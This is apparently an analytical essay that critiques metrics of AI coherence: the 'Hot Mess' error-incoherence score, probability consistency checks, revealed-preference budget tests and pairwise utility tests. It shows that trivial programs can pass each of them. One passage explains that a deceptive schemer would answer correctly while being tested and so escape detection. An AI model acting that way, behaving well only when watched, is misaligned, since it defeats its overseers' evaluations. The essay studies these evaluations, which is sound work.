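- A synthetic task, in which small transformers learned to imitate a program that walks step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

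For each software test, the error is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the pass rate, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio is again *p*. The same is true of a safety question with two options, where a model scores 0.9 if it gives the aligned answer 90% of the time, 0.5 if it picks at random, and 0 if it always gives the other answer. When the model answers in free text instead, there is no target answer, so bias can't be measured. For these answers, the paper converts the text into numerical vectors and reports only how far they spread.

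The Hot Mess study's most consistent finding is that errors were less consistent on questions where a model reasoned longer and on tasks where it took more actions. This held in all the main settings. The study also split the samples for each question at the median length, which keeps the question fixed, and the longer half again had much higher error-incoherence. Accuracy was about the same in both halves.

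By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved performance and slightly lowered error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper suggests that larger budgets leave room for backtracking and correcting errors, but the companies do not publish how the budgets work.

Averaging answers also lowered error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* samples divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, so it makes even random guessing look coherent. The average of 32 random letters has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75/32 = 0.023, so error-incoherence drops from 0.5 for a single letter to 0.03. That average is close to the "25% each" policy and still contains no information about the question. Averaging is useful for reducing error, but the fall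 in error-incoherence it produces is not evidence that the model itself is more coherent.

### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. On the easy groups, larger models had more consistent errors. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

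The abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, calls this selective because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments on model size. A co-author replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the question. But those two are the survey and the synthetic task, neither of which measures what the language-model tests measure.

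The survey records opinions. In the synthetic task, the models always choose the most probable next token, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and the variance must come from the 4,096 different starting points. A model that never moved would end where it started, at points scattered around the minimum, so nearly all of its error would count as variance. On the multiple-choice tests, the share of error due to variance is 0 for a policy that does nothing. The synthetic result, that larger models reduce bias faster than variance, may well be right about models that imitate optimisers, but it is weak additional evidence for the claim about language models.

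The pattern on MMLU also has a more mundane possible explanation. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question, so its error-incoherence is 0. A middle-sized model that answers correctly 30% of the time has an error-incoherence of at least 0.3, and a large model that answers correctly 60% of the time has one of at least 0.6. Ordinary gains in accuracy can therefore raise error-incoherence.

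Easy questions can show the reverse trend because of mistakes in the answer key. The paper assumes there are none. Suppose the key is wrong on two of 100 easy questions, and a model gives the true answer 99% of the time, with random slips. Variance then accounts for about 0.33 of its measured Brier error, because the two bad questions consistently supply most of that error. For a better model that gives the true answer 99.9% of the time, the share is about 0.05. The better model looks far more coherent because it makes fewer random mistakes, while the error from the faulty key stays almost the same. Checking whether this happened in the study would require the per-question data, but either trend could occur without a change in how models pursue goals.

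### Which inference the rock refutes

Replying to RobertM, a co-author accepts the objection about the broken model but argues that the rock's score is undefined until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with it. The formula supports this, since bias is undefined without a target. But the multiple-choice tests supply a target. A rock entered for GPQA would return nothing the scorer could parse, receive equal odds across the answers to every question, and get a perfect score of 0.

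David Johnston's defence, that such objects lie outside the range of capability the study is about, is stronger than it may seem. The study's main inference is from a high score to the absence of a stable wrong goal. A rock has a low score and no goal, so it is a counterexample to the opposite inference, from consistent errors to a goal. The rock is still a fair objection to that opposite inference, which the paper's wording suggests by equating bias-dominated failure with misalignment.

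The defence is weaker for the trends with model size. Those comparisons start with small models, which are most likely to be stuck on a wrong answer because they know too little. RobertM's distinction between lack of ability and lack of propensity matters here. The co-author said they did not understand the distinction, but it seems clear enough. For example, a small model that cannot follow the path to the minimum and a capable model that deliberately heads elsewhere can miss by the same distance in the same direction.

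### Stable goals with inconsistent errors

A counterexample refutes the study's main inference only if it scores high on incoherence and still has a stable goal. The 99% model in the table may be one. RobertM gives a more extreme case, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asks why its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone. A co-author replied that this is a much better position to be in, because any goal such a model pursued against its training would not be consistent across copies or over time.

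Error-incoherence doesn't support so strong a reply, because it describes only the few errors that remain and not the successes, which may all serve one goal. If squared bias and variance each shrink by a power law as models grow, but at different rates, then their ratio approaches 0 or infinity and error-incoherence approaches 0 or 1, however small the total error becomes. A model could therefore approach zero error while its error-incoherence approaches 1. Hägele and colleagues now say in their revised blog post that the measure concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur.

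Optimal randomness is another counterexample, and the Brier formula can be used to calculate scores for the rock-paper-scissors case. Suppose the target is the best strategy against a skilled opponent, which is to play each move a third of the time, and the formula is applied to single moves. The perfect player's average equals the target, so its error of 2/3 is all variance and its score is 1. A player who always chooses rock also has an error of 2/3, but it is all bias, so the score is 0.

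The commenter who raised mixed strategies made the same point about exploration and creative writing, where a model that produced the same text every time would be nearly useless. The objection doesn't affect the figures for GPQA, MMLU or SWE-bench, which have fixed targets, but it is a reason against applying the metric to settings with opponents, such as negotiation or security. These are among the settings where a capable system with a bad goal would be most dangerous.

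RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well because they are being tested. A co-author disagrees, arguing that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its makers don't want, so its failures are bias. That is right once the failures happen, but during testing a competent schemer would give the right answers apart from random slips. It would look just like an honest model with the same accuracy, and the share of error due to variance would be close to 1 for both.

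Johnston gives the best argument that the score is still informative. A system that plans well but has the wrong objective usually knows the best action for that objective and takes it, so it should fail in the same way each time, except where randomising is at least as good. His example is an agent that had learned to run to the right in a platform game instead of collecting a coin. A merely confused system need not fail consistently. If so, inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing the wrong goal in the situations where they occur. Johnston says it would be well calibrated to call the paper's evidence "extremely weak", which seems about right for models that may act differently outside the test.

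### What the length result leaves open

One reader of the LessWrong post thought the link between reasoning length and inconsistency was trivial. The reader argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, mistakes are variance, and coherent misalignment has no reason to grow as well, so the ratio of variance to total error must rise. But mistakes aren't always variance, because a model can make the same mistake every time. On a single question, becoming less accurate lowers the range of possible values for this ratio when it is computed from Brier scores. A model that is right 99% of the time must have a ratio of at least 0.99, while one that is never right can have a ratio of at most 1/3. The study could have found that failures were more consistent on tasks with long reasoning.

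A second critic on LessWrong accepts the correlation but doubts that it reflects anything about the models. The critic suggests that many questions have one or two wrong answers that a short argument can make plausible, and several more that need a long argument. Longer chains of reasoning would then end in more varied answers, whoever produced them. The split at the median length holds the question fixed, but it can't rule out this explanation, because the proposed effect occurs within a single question.

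Uncertainty would have a similar effect. A model that is uncertain between two options may both reason for longer and end up choosing either one, in which case the length is a symptom of the inconsistency, not its cause. The results on reasoning budgets fit this explanation somewhat better than the idea that longer reasoning makes models erratic, since most models became slightly more consistent when allowed to reason for longer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that sets the length of reasoning at random, which budgets do only roughly.

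The remaining finding is still useful to people who deploy agents. On tasks where current models work for longer, their failures are more often ones that another attempt might avoid. When actions are reversible, for instance, a deployer can run the agent several times. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over attempts is usually impossible when actions are irreversible.

### The new name

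The concession that the metric covers only "cross-sample error-consistency" led to a revision. The revised paper renames "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" but keeps the same formula, and the conference abstract still uses the old term. In the blog post, a heading quoted by RobertM that made a point about "supercoherence" now says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. The finding that variance dominates on "complex tasks" now refers to "long tasks", and the results are described as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". A co-author apologised for parts of the original post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

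The new name is an improvement because it makes clear that successes don't count. But the change is incomplete, since the revised abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" and predicts a future in which AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

Besides the data, that prediction rests on the survey and on an argument that language models are dynamical systems, which trace a path through a space of possible states, and that systems which optimise a fixed objective are vanishingly rare among these. RobertM replies, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. A co-author agreed, and said the point was that almost every property we want takes hard work to instil. But as RobertM observes, AI companies are doing that work by training models to complete long and difficult tasks. The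 argument does not establish whether training makes a model a competent optimiser before or after it gives the model the right goal.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the variance finding but objects to the step from variance to "incoherence" and to the advice for regulators that might follow. An organisation that watched only for erratic output would miss what Kinne calls epistemic drift, in which a system stays consistent while its answers gradually diverge from reality. The decomposition would register this drift as bias if the answer key were up to date, but would miss it if the key were as outdated as the model or if there were no key. The Hot Mess study acknowledges that its method needs well-defined targets and so is of little use for open-ended or hidden goals.

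### Reporting the parts

Most of the problem comes from publishing the ratio alone. In the appendix, squared bias and variance on GPQA both rise with reasoning length, and variance rises faster. Suppose, to take invented figures, that squared bias rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and variance from 0.1 to 0.6. Error-incoherence then rises from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the amount of consistent error has doubled. The ratio alone would reassure someone worried about systematic mistakes on long tasks, when the separate figures should make them more worried.

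Reporting accuracy, squared bias and variance together also corrects the ranking in the table of null scores. "Always A" has an error of 1.5 and an accuracy of 25%, so its score of 0 is clearly not a sign of competence. The 99% model has an error of only 0.02, so its score of 0.99 is less alarming. The die and the "25% each" policy have the same accuracy and bias, which shows that the gap between their scores comes from their output format. A histogram of success rates per question would also help, because it separates a model that occasionally fails on any question from one that fails on the same few every time. It would also help identify faulty answer keys, which should cluster among the questions that the best models always get "wrong".

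An arbitrary lookup table, a false belief and a deliberate wrong answer can all produce the same accuracy and squared bias, with zero variance, so these columns cannot explain why an error is consistent.

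## Tests of rational probabilities and budget choices

An arbitrary lookup table can get a perfect score on any metric that only repeats or rewords one question at a time. The laws of probability and the theory of consumer choice link the answers to different questions, so tests based on them catch most such tables. For example, a table that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain 70% may return the same answers every time, but anyone who bets against both at those odds is certain to profit. Some very simple policies still get perfect scores on these tests, and the questions the tester picks determine which ones.

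### What a representation theorem guarantees

A representation theorem proves that behaviour obeys a set of axioms if and only if some objective rationalises it, meaning that an agent with that objective could have behaved in exactly that way. The objective may be a probability distribution, a utility function or both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries is one example. Andrews proposes using other representation theorems to test language models on invented choice problems without an answer key. The tester gives the model a role, such as weather forecaster, collects its answers to a batch of problems and computes how far they depart from the axioms. Savage's classic axioms cover an agent's preferences between every conceivable pair of options, so Andrews relies on theorems that apply to a finite set of answers.

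These tests are attractive because they are complete. If a model's answers obey the axioms, at least one objective explains them all, so no further test of the same answers can reveal that kind of irrationality. But the theorem guarantees only that such an objective exists, not that anything inside the system resembles it, which is why Andrews warns that the objective could be arbitrary.

The theorem also lets anyone construct a null policy by picking an objective, working out which choices would maximise it and writing a program that makes those choices. The program must pass the test, because anything that maximises an objective of the right kind obeys the axioms. A more thorough version of the test cannot exclude such programs without also excluding agents that really have the objective.

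### Probabilities and sure losses

For probabilities, the relevant theorem is de Finetti's, from 1937. A set of stated probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if it fits some proper probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Andrews measures departures by the size of the best Dutch book. If a model gives events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ the probabilities $p(E_1),\dots,p(E_n)$, its sure loss is

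$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is a bettor's stake on event $E_i$, negative if they bet against it, and the bold 1 equals one if the event happens in state $\omega$ and zero otherwise. The stakes add up to at most 1, so $L$ is the profit per unit staked that the bettor can guarantee. $L$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and it can be computed quickly by linear programming.

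A program that assigns equal probability to every elementary outcome is coherent. For example, three yes-or-no facts about tomorrow's weather combine into eight elementary outcomes, and the program can calculate any event's probability by counting the outcomes the event covers and dividing by eight. Its sure loss is zero, although it uses no information about the weather. A program that puts 100% on the first outcome in the list is just as coherent, and so is one that assigns the eight outcomes arbitrary probabilities adding up to 1 and uses them consistently.

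Answering 50% to everything is a cruder policy, and its score depends on the events tested. It passes a negation check, since 50% for rain and 50% for no rain add up to 100%. It fails on three events of which exactly one must happen, such as a home win, a draw and an away win. A bettor can sell the program a bet on each outcome that pays 1/3 if that outcome happens. At the program's price of 0.5 per unit, the bettor collects 3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/2 and pays out 1/3, for a guaranteed profit of 1/6. With *n* such events and a stake of 1/*n* on each, the program loses 1/2 − 1/*n*, which is 0.4 per unit staked in a ten-horse race.

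If the events have no logical connection, any probabilities are coherent, including random ones. A policy that reports a uniformly random number for each question would therefore pass a test on rain in Boston and an election in Brazil. When asked about an event and its negation, it loses an average of 1/6 per unit staked.

### Calibration and resolution

Once the outcomes are known, a tester can check calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, this forecaster says "30%" every day, which doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

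Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a test contains an event, its negation, and three mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility. Exactly two of the five events will happen, so a program that assigns 40% to each is calibrated. But its probabilities add up to 80% for the pair and 120% for the trio, so a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from either set.

The remedy for the base-rate forecaster is to score resolution as well, which is how far the forecasts separate the days when the event is likely from the days when it isn't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score contains both. For yes-or-no events the Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², half the version used above for multiple-choice questions, and

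$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The sum runs over the different forecasts *f*ₖ. Each is given on *n*ₖ of the *N* days, the event happens on a share *o*ₖ of those days, and *ō* is the base rate. If it rains on 30% of days, the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

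| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| A new random number every day | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 60% on 40 days, 10% on the other 60, and right about both | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The same, with the two forecasts swapped | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Resolution alone would be a bad metric. The random forecaster gets the highest possible value because each number occurs on only one day, so every group is all rain or all dry. The forecaster who swaps the two numbers still gets full credit for telling the days apart. Only the combined metric ranks the five forecasters sensibly.

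The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. If it believes the chance is *q* and reports *f*, its expected score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *f* = *q*. The base-rate forecaster's 0.21 is the natural null score, and improvements on it measure what a forecaster knows about individual days.

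### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

Scoring rules compare forecasts with outcomes, so a forecast about 2028 can't be scored until then. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether coherence could stand in for accuracy in the meantime. They generated sets of logically related questions and applied ten checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%. Another, the conditional check, requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a kind of logarithmic prediction market. Giving an event 50% and its negation 60% scores about 0.01, the threshold for counting as a failure.

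Paleka and colleagues point out that a bad forecaster could answer 50% to every question and pass three of the checks: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, which requires a forecast to equal the average of its values with and without a further fact. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check (50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%), a longer version with three events, and one that splits "P or Q" into "P" and "Q but not P". By the paper's formula, its violations on these are about 0.07, 0.19 and 0.17, so its average over all ten checks is 0.04. That is a better score than the 0.06 averaged by OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models.

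A program that assigns 0% to every question passes nine of the ten checks and fails only the negation check, where its violation is infinite. No constant can pass all ten, because the negation check requires 50% and the conditional check requires a number equal to its own square, which means 0% or 100%.

Among real language-model forecasters, though, consistency predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested systems built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, on resolved questions. The average violation correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from prediction markets, depending on how they measured violations, and at 0.49 or 0.66 on questions generated from news articles. The models' error rates on a test of general knowledge correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions.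 Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because better models tend to have more of both. The sample of forecasters was also small.

The conditional checks were among the best predictors, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check correlated positively on the market questions but negatively on the news questions. This pattern makes sense if a check is informative to the extent that a trivial policy fails it. A forecaster can pass the negation check by always answering 50%, but passing the conditional checks requires some understanding of how events depend on each other, or at least the ability to multiply probabilities.

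Before computing the correlations, Paleka and colleagues removed forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, since including weak and inconsistent models would have made the correlations look stronger. A program that always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, so it would have stayed in the sample as an outlier with few consistency violations and no skill.

Researchers also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted each answer to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. So the correlation between consistency and accuracy holds across systems not adjusted for consistency, but it may not hold once they are. The same problem arises when developers add consistency penalties to training.

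### Budget choices and Afriat's theorem

Economists test preferences similarly, using purchases instead of bets. In round *t* the agent faces prices *p*ₜ and spends its whole income on a bundle *x*ₜ, a list of quantities of each good. If it could have afforded another bundle *x*ₛ in that round, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ, its choice directly reveals that it likes *x*ₜ at least as much as *x*ₛ. By transitivity, a chain of such comparisons implies that it likes the first bundle at least as much as the last.

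The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of these comparisons ranks *x*ₜ at least as high as *x*ₛ, then *x*ₜ was not strictly cheaper than *x*ₛ in round *s*. Otherwise the agent could have bought a bundle it likes at least as much and had money left over for more.

Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that rises as the agent gets more. Requiring the function to rise rules out a constant utility function, which would fit any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains that the function is still never unique, because any increasing transformation of it also fits the data, and that a finite set of choices cannot reveal whether the true function is continuous or concave.

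Real choices nearly always contain some violations, so researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest number *e* between 0 and 1 at which all violations disappear when a comparison counts only if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *e* *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret 1 − *e* as the largest fraction of the budget that the agent wastes through inconsistent choices. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) gives a more exact interpretation. If the CCEI is 0.9, then for any well-behaved utility function the agent might have, it could have reached the same utility in at least one round with a budget almost 10% smaller. The index therefore reflects the agent's worst inconsistency rather than its typical one.

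A policy that spends fixed shares of its income passes GARP exactly. Spending 70% on food and 30% on everything else, at any prices, maximises the Cobb–Douglas utility function $U=x_1^{0.7}x_2^{0.3}$. A program can do this without reading the prices, by always outputting "70, 30". Its purchases look like a sensible response to prices, but the quantities change from round to round only because the same money buys less of a good that has become more expensive.

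### The power of a test

A pass means little if almost anyone would pass. The power of a test is the probability that it catches a system that chooses at random, and two budgets are enough to show how low it can be. Let the agent face

$$x_1+2x_2=12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x_1+x_2=12.$$

Good 2 is more expensive in the first budget, and good 1 is more expensive in the second. If the agent spends a share *w* of its income on good 1 in the first budget, it buys 12*w* units of good 1 and 6(1 − *w*) units of good 2. At the second budget's prices, this bundle costs 2 × 12*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 18*w*, so the agent can afford it with its income of 12 only if *w* is at most 1/3. By symmetry, the agent can afford the bundle from the second budget at the first budget's prices only if it spent at most a third of its income on good 2. A violation requires both conditions, so the agent must spend at least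 two-thirds of its income on the more expensive good in both budgets. An agent that chooses its spending shares uniformly at random does so with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

| Policy on the two budgets | Chance of violating GARP | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Spends fixed shares | 0 | 1 |
| Spends uniformly random shares | 1/9 | 0.98 |
| Spends everything on one good, picked by coin flip | 1/4 | 0.88 |
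| Spends everything on the dearer good | 1 | 0.50 |

A random chooser with a CCEI of 0.98 would look more rational than most people in published experiments. The policy in the last row has the most obvious purpose of the four, since it could describe a buyer who wants to show off. It fails because such a buyer values the price itself, which Afriat's theorem doesn't allow for.

The standard remedy, which Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate agents that pick a uniformly random point on each budget line and to report how many of them violate GARP. Selten's 1991 measure of predictive success is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who would. On the two budgets above, the highest possible score is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, which fairly reflects how poorly the test distinguishes real subjects from random choosers.

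The test gets stronger with more rounds but weaker with more goods. Andrews suggests that GARP may be a more demanding test of language models in richer settings than the two-good experiments so far, since data from the models are cheap. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for any fixed number of rounds, the share of random spending that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their opening example, adding a third good raises that share from 82% to 95%. With ten rounds, 24 goods and prices as dispersed as those in American grocery data, the share is 99.96%.

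A violation requires at least one bundle weighted heavily towards goods that were cheaper in another round. Random spending is often lopsided when there are two goods, but over 24 goods it usually spreads out, so the bundle costs roughly what an average bundle would cost at the other round's prices.

Crawford and Tian find that further assumptions about utility can restore much of the test's power to reject random spending. If utility must also be a sum of separate utilities for six groups of four goods, the share of random spending that passes in the same setting falls to 0.5%. Fixed spending shares still pass, because the logarithm of a Cobb–Douglas utility function is a sum with one term for each good.

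### The GPT experiments

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known budget study of a language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between two options in 25 rounds with varying rates of return. There were four settings, each with its own pair of options: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Each setting ran 100 times. The average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, and 81 to 95 of the 100 runs in each setting had no violations. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

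By Bronars's standard, GPT-3.5 was certainly not choosing at random. Of the simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated GARP, so the model's predictive success was between 81% and 95%, compared with 43% to 79% for people.

But the benchmark is only a random policy. A program that answers "50, 50" every time spends fixed shares, so it has a CCEI of 1 and a predictive success of 99.9%, higher than the model's in every setting. Chen and colleagues worried that the model's choices might cluster in one place, so they also checked that quantities fall as prices rise. They correlated the ratio of the quantities with the ratio of the prices, and the model scored between −0.95 and −0.99, where −1 is the best possible. The "50, 50" program scores exactly −1 because it spends fixed shares. Correlating prices with the share of points, which never changes, would have detected the program's fixed answer.

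GPT-3.5 moved points towards the option with the better return, so it was not simply answering "50, 50" either. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, the weight on one option and the curvature. The curvature is 0 for an agent that spends fixed shares, and it was between 0.47 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5.

Another simple program fits those estimates closely. It splits the 100 points in proportion to the two rates printed in the question, so that returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point give 80 points and 20. This rule maximises $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$, and it has a CCEI of 1, a price correlation of −1, a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5. The model's estimated weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four settings. People's estimates differed widely between settings, as one might expect for choices involving risk, patience, generosity and food. Copying a ratio from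 the prompt is a simpler explanation of the model's estimates than having the same preferences in all four settings, although that is also possible.

A second power calculation fits this reading. Chen and colleagues created artificial subjects by randomly combining choices from different people or from different GPT-3.5 runs. Those built from people's choices violated GARP at least 95% of the time, but those built from GPT-3.5's choices did so only 8% to 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 followed much the same rule in every run, so choices from different runs were nearly as consistent with one another as choices from a single run.

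The strongest evidence against stable preferences comes from rewording the question. Giving the price as "1.25 points for 1 dollar" instead of "1 point for 0.8 dollars" left the budgets unchanged, but the model's average CCEI fell to between 0.88 and 0.90 in three settings and to 0.698 in the task of sharing with a stranger. Judging from the differences Chen and colleagues report, random choosers average about 0.72 on such budgets, so the model did no better than chance in that task after the rewording. Offering 11 fixed options also lowered the scores, to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less.

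Chen and colleagues speculate that in unfamiliar formats the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". If it had chosen a 50-50 split every time, its CCEI would have been 1. The low score may come from mixing two simple rules, either of which would have passed alone.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average CCEIs between 0.994 and 1.000. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994. All four scored well above random choosers. Giving the models different personas didn't change the scores significantly. Putting all 25 rounds in one prompt or replacing open answers with a list of options lowered the scores of the two small models.

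Neither result separates these models from the fixed-share program, which also scores 1 regardless of persona. Wang and colleagues' comparison with people doesn't either. They drew one CCEI from a model and one from a human subject, and asked which was more likely to have come from the human group. All four models passed this version of the Turing test, while random choosers failed. The human scores came from Chen and colleagues' experiment, where more than half of the subjects in both tasks had a perfect 1. The "50, 50" program always scores 1, the most common human score, so it should pass every time.

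### Comparing scores across tests

Because the CCEI depends on the budgets, a score of 0.95 in one experiment isn't comparable with 0.95 in another. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that subtracting a random chooser's score can fail to correct for this. Random choosers may score the same on two sets of budgets while an agent that switches between two sets of preferences scores differently on each. In another of Echenique's examples, the agent's preferences become less stable but its score indicates more rationality. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, cite further evidence that the index is highly sensitive to the design of the test, and object to Andrews's proposal partly for that reason.

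*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. For instance, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found near-perfect transitivity in twelve models choosing between investments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, but moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it.

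A more useful comparison would run the same budgets with different goods. An agent that wants food should shift its points if the tester replaces the tomatoes with gravel. The "50, 50" program and the one that copies the ratio of the rates would both spend as many points on gravel as they had on tomatoes. This comparison applies to budgets the method of pairing an edit that shouldn't matter with one that should. Unlike GARP, it tests whether the agent has a preference about the goods.

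### Stricter theories of choice

Another response is to demand more than GARP. Dembo and colleagues analyse an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets in each of 50 rounds. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states, and the people knew the probability of only one state. Twenty of them satisfied GARP. One of those twenty also satisfied a stricter test, which requires choices to respect what is known about the odds, for instance by never accepting a gamble when a clearly better one costs the same. Nobody passed the strictest test, which checks whether choices maximise expected utility with equal odds on the three states.

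Some null policies fail the stricter tests. A program that always spends its whole budget on the first asset satisfies GARP, since it maximises the amount it holds of that asset. It fails when the theory treats the assets' states as interchangeable, because it keeps buying the first asset even when another with equally good prospects is cheaper. But a program that always splits its spending equally passes all the tests, because it maximises the expected logarithm of its payout with equal odds on the three states, a standard example of expected utility.

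The same problem affects the most demanding test in Andrews's proposal, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain an agent's investments. The test uses Echenique and Saito's 2015 theorem, and Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to a language model. Any policy that keeps the share of its budget spent on each asset fixed and positive passes, because those shares can serve as the agent's beliefs. A program that always puts 70% of its money on the asset that pays if it rains would count as a rational investor who thinks the chance of rain is 70%.

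## Tests of consistent preferences between pairs of options

Budget tests only work for goods that have prices. To compare outcomes such as lower global poverty and receiving a pet parrot, researchers usually ask a language model to choose between two at a time, then check whether all its choices fit one ranking. A program that stores an arbitrary answer for every pair does badly on such a test, because its answers soon contradict one another. A program that always picks the first option can score perfectly or very badly, depending on how the tester orders the options.

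### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the two outcomes, asked again and pooled the answers.

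They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If outcome *x* has mean utility *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ², the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Equal means give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the mean of *x* pulls ahead. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the procedure concentrates on rarely compared outcomes whose fitted utilities are close.

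Two scores summarise the result. The cycle rate is the share of triples in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The utilities are fitted to some of the pairs, and held-out accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs on which they correctly predict the model's preference. The cycle rate was below 1% in the largest models, and held-out accuracy rose with model size. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

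### The first-option policy in three designs

Suppose a tester numbers the outcomes and always lists the lower number first. A program that always picks the first option will then choose outcome 1 over outcome 2, outcome 2 over outcome 3, and so on. Its choices contain no cycles and rank the outcomes in the order the tester numbered them, and the fitted utilities predict every held-out choice.

If the tester asks about each pair once, with the two options in random order, each of the program's choices amounts to a coin toss. Three pairs have 2³ = 8 patterns of choices, two of which are cycles, so the cycle rate is 1/4. Held-out accuracy falls to 50%.

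If the tester asks about each pair in both orders and pools the answers, the program picks each outcome exactly half the time, so it looks indifferent between all of them. Its scores then depend on small decisions in the code. Drawing one simulated answer per pair from these probabilities produces cycles in a quarter of triples, while counting only majority preferences produces none. Held-out accuracy can be 100%, about 50% or undefined, depending on how the code treats ties.

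| Policy | Cycle rate, fixed order | Cycle rate, random order | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 0 | 25% | Every pair 50/50 |
| Uniform random | 25% | 25% | Every pair near 50/50 |
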